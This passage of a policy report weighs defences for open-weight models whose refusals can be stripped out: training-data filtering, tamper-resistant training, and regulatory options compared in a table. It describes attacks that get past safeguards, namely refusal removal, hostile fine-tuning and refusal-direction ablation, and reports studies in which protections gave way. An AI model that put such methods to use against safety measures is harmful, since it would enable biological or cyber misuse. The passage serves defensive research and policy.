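The remaining approach is to filter the training data, so that a misuser who removes a model's refusals gets a model that knows less about dangerous subjects. In the safety-gap formula $D = a \times c$, removing refusals raises $c$, the rate of compliance, while filtering lowers $a$, the model's accuracy on dangerous subjects. Suppose, again for illustration, that a model complies with 90% of requests once its refusals are removed. If its accuracy is 80%, its effective dangerous capability is 0.72. If filtering has cut its accuracy to 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, its effective dangerous capability is 0.27, and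 a tool that removes refusals cannot restore the lost accuracy.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the main test in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used a list of suspicious terms and then a classifier to remove material relevant to biological weapons from the training text, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computing, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of biothreat-related text, outperforming defences added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten.

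The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool retrieved. Vaccine researchers and misusers can therefore both supply the missing papers. The models were also small by current standards, and larger ones may infer some of the missing facts from the remaining training data.

Filtering training data is harder for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it. A developer that removed it would have a worse programming assistant. Data filtering would probably have done little to prevent the misuse that worried Anthropic, though it could have limited help with biological weapons. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of its gpt-oss models. Before release, it also fine-tuned the larger model for harmful tasks, as an attacker might,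 and concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below its threshold for high capability.

Tamper-resistant training keeps the data and tries to make a safeguard survive editing. The software repeatedly attacks a copy of the model during training, then adjusts the original so that the attack would have achieved less. In simplified form, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L_{\text{danger}}(A(\theta)) + \lambda \, L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

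Here $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack. The first term is large when the attacked copy is good at dangerous tasks, and the second is large when the original is bad at ordinary ones. The weight $\lambda$ reflects how much the developer values usefulness. ReFAT applies a similar idea to one attack, removal of the refusal direction.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then showed that small changes to an attack's settings could defeat such protections. ReFAT and the decoy defence also gave way to stronger attacks in the 2026 tests. Filtering therefore looks like the more durable protection for biological knowledge, while tamper resistance mainly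 makes attacks harder.

A regulator could enforce either by testing how well models withstand an attack with a fixed budget before release. Such a rule would bind only developers in the regulator's jurisdiction and would not cover models already online. A developer that filtered too much would have to train the model further or start again to correct the mistake.

### The options side by side

The table treats withholding a method and delaying the weights as two forms of one option. Its fourth column applies each option to GLM-5.3.

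| Option | What it covers | Who must comply | Misuse it would have stopped | Cost to defenders | Enforcement | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to publish | Papers, toolkits or both | Researchers and programmers | Probably none, since the method was in print | High | Weak against individuals and abroad | Easy to repeal, but lost research may not return |
| Notification | New toolkits | Their authors | None directly | Low | Weak, though compliance is cheap | Easy |
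| Withholding or delay | Code, vectors or new weights | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Some early attacks, by giving defenders two weeks | Low to moderate | None | Easy until publication, then impossible |
| Platform rules | Modified models | Hosting sites | Casual downloads | Low with vetted access | Good on large sites | Easy |
| Duties on sellers | Hosted access to modified models | Firms that sell it | Some anonymous paid use | Low for companies, higher for individuals | Good at home, weak abroad | Easy |
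| Protection before release | New open-weight models | Their developers | Little hacking, perhaps more biological misuse | Moderate if filtering is broad | Good where developers are in reach | Hard for a finished model |

Only the licence and a compulsory notification rule require classifying the toolkit itself as dual-use. Under American export law, BIS would also have to narrow the exclusion for published software before either could apply to code that anyone can download. An author can withhold a refusal vector without any official classification, although that private judgement is close to what "dual-use" means in research policy. Platform rules, duties on sellers and protection before release apply to models and services, so a government could adopt all three without classifying IBM's libraries or even Heretic.
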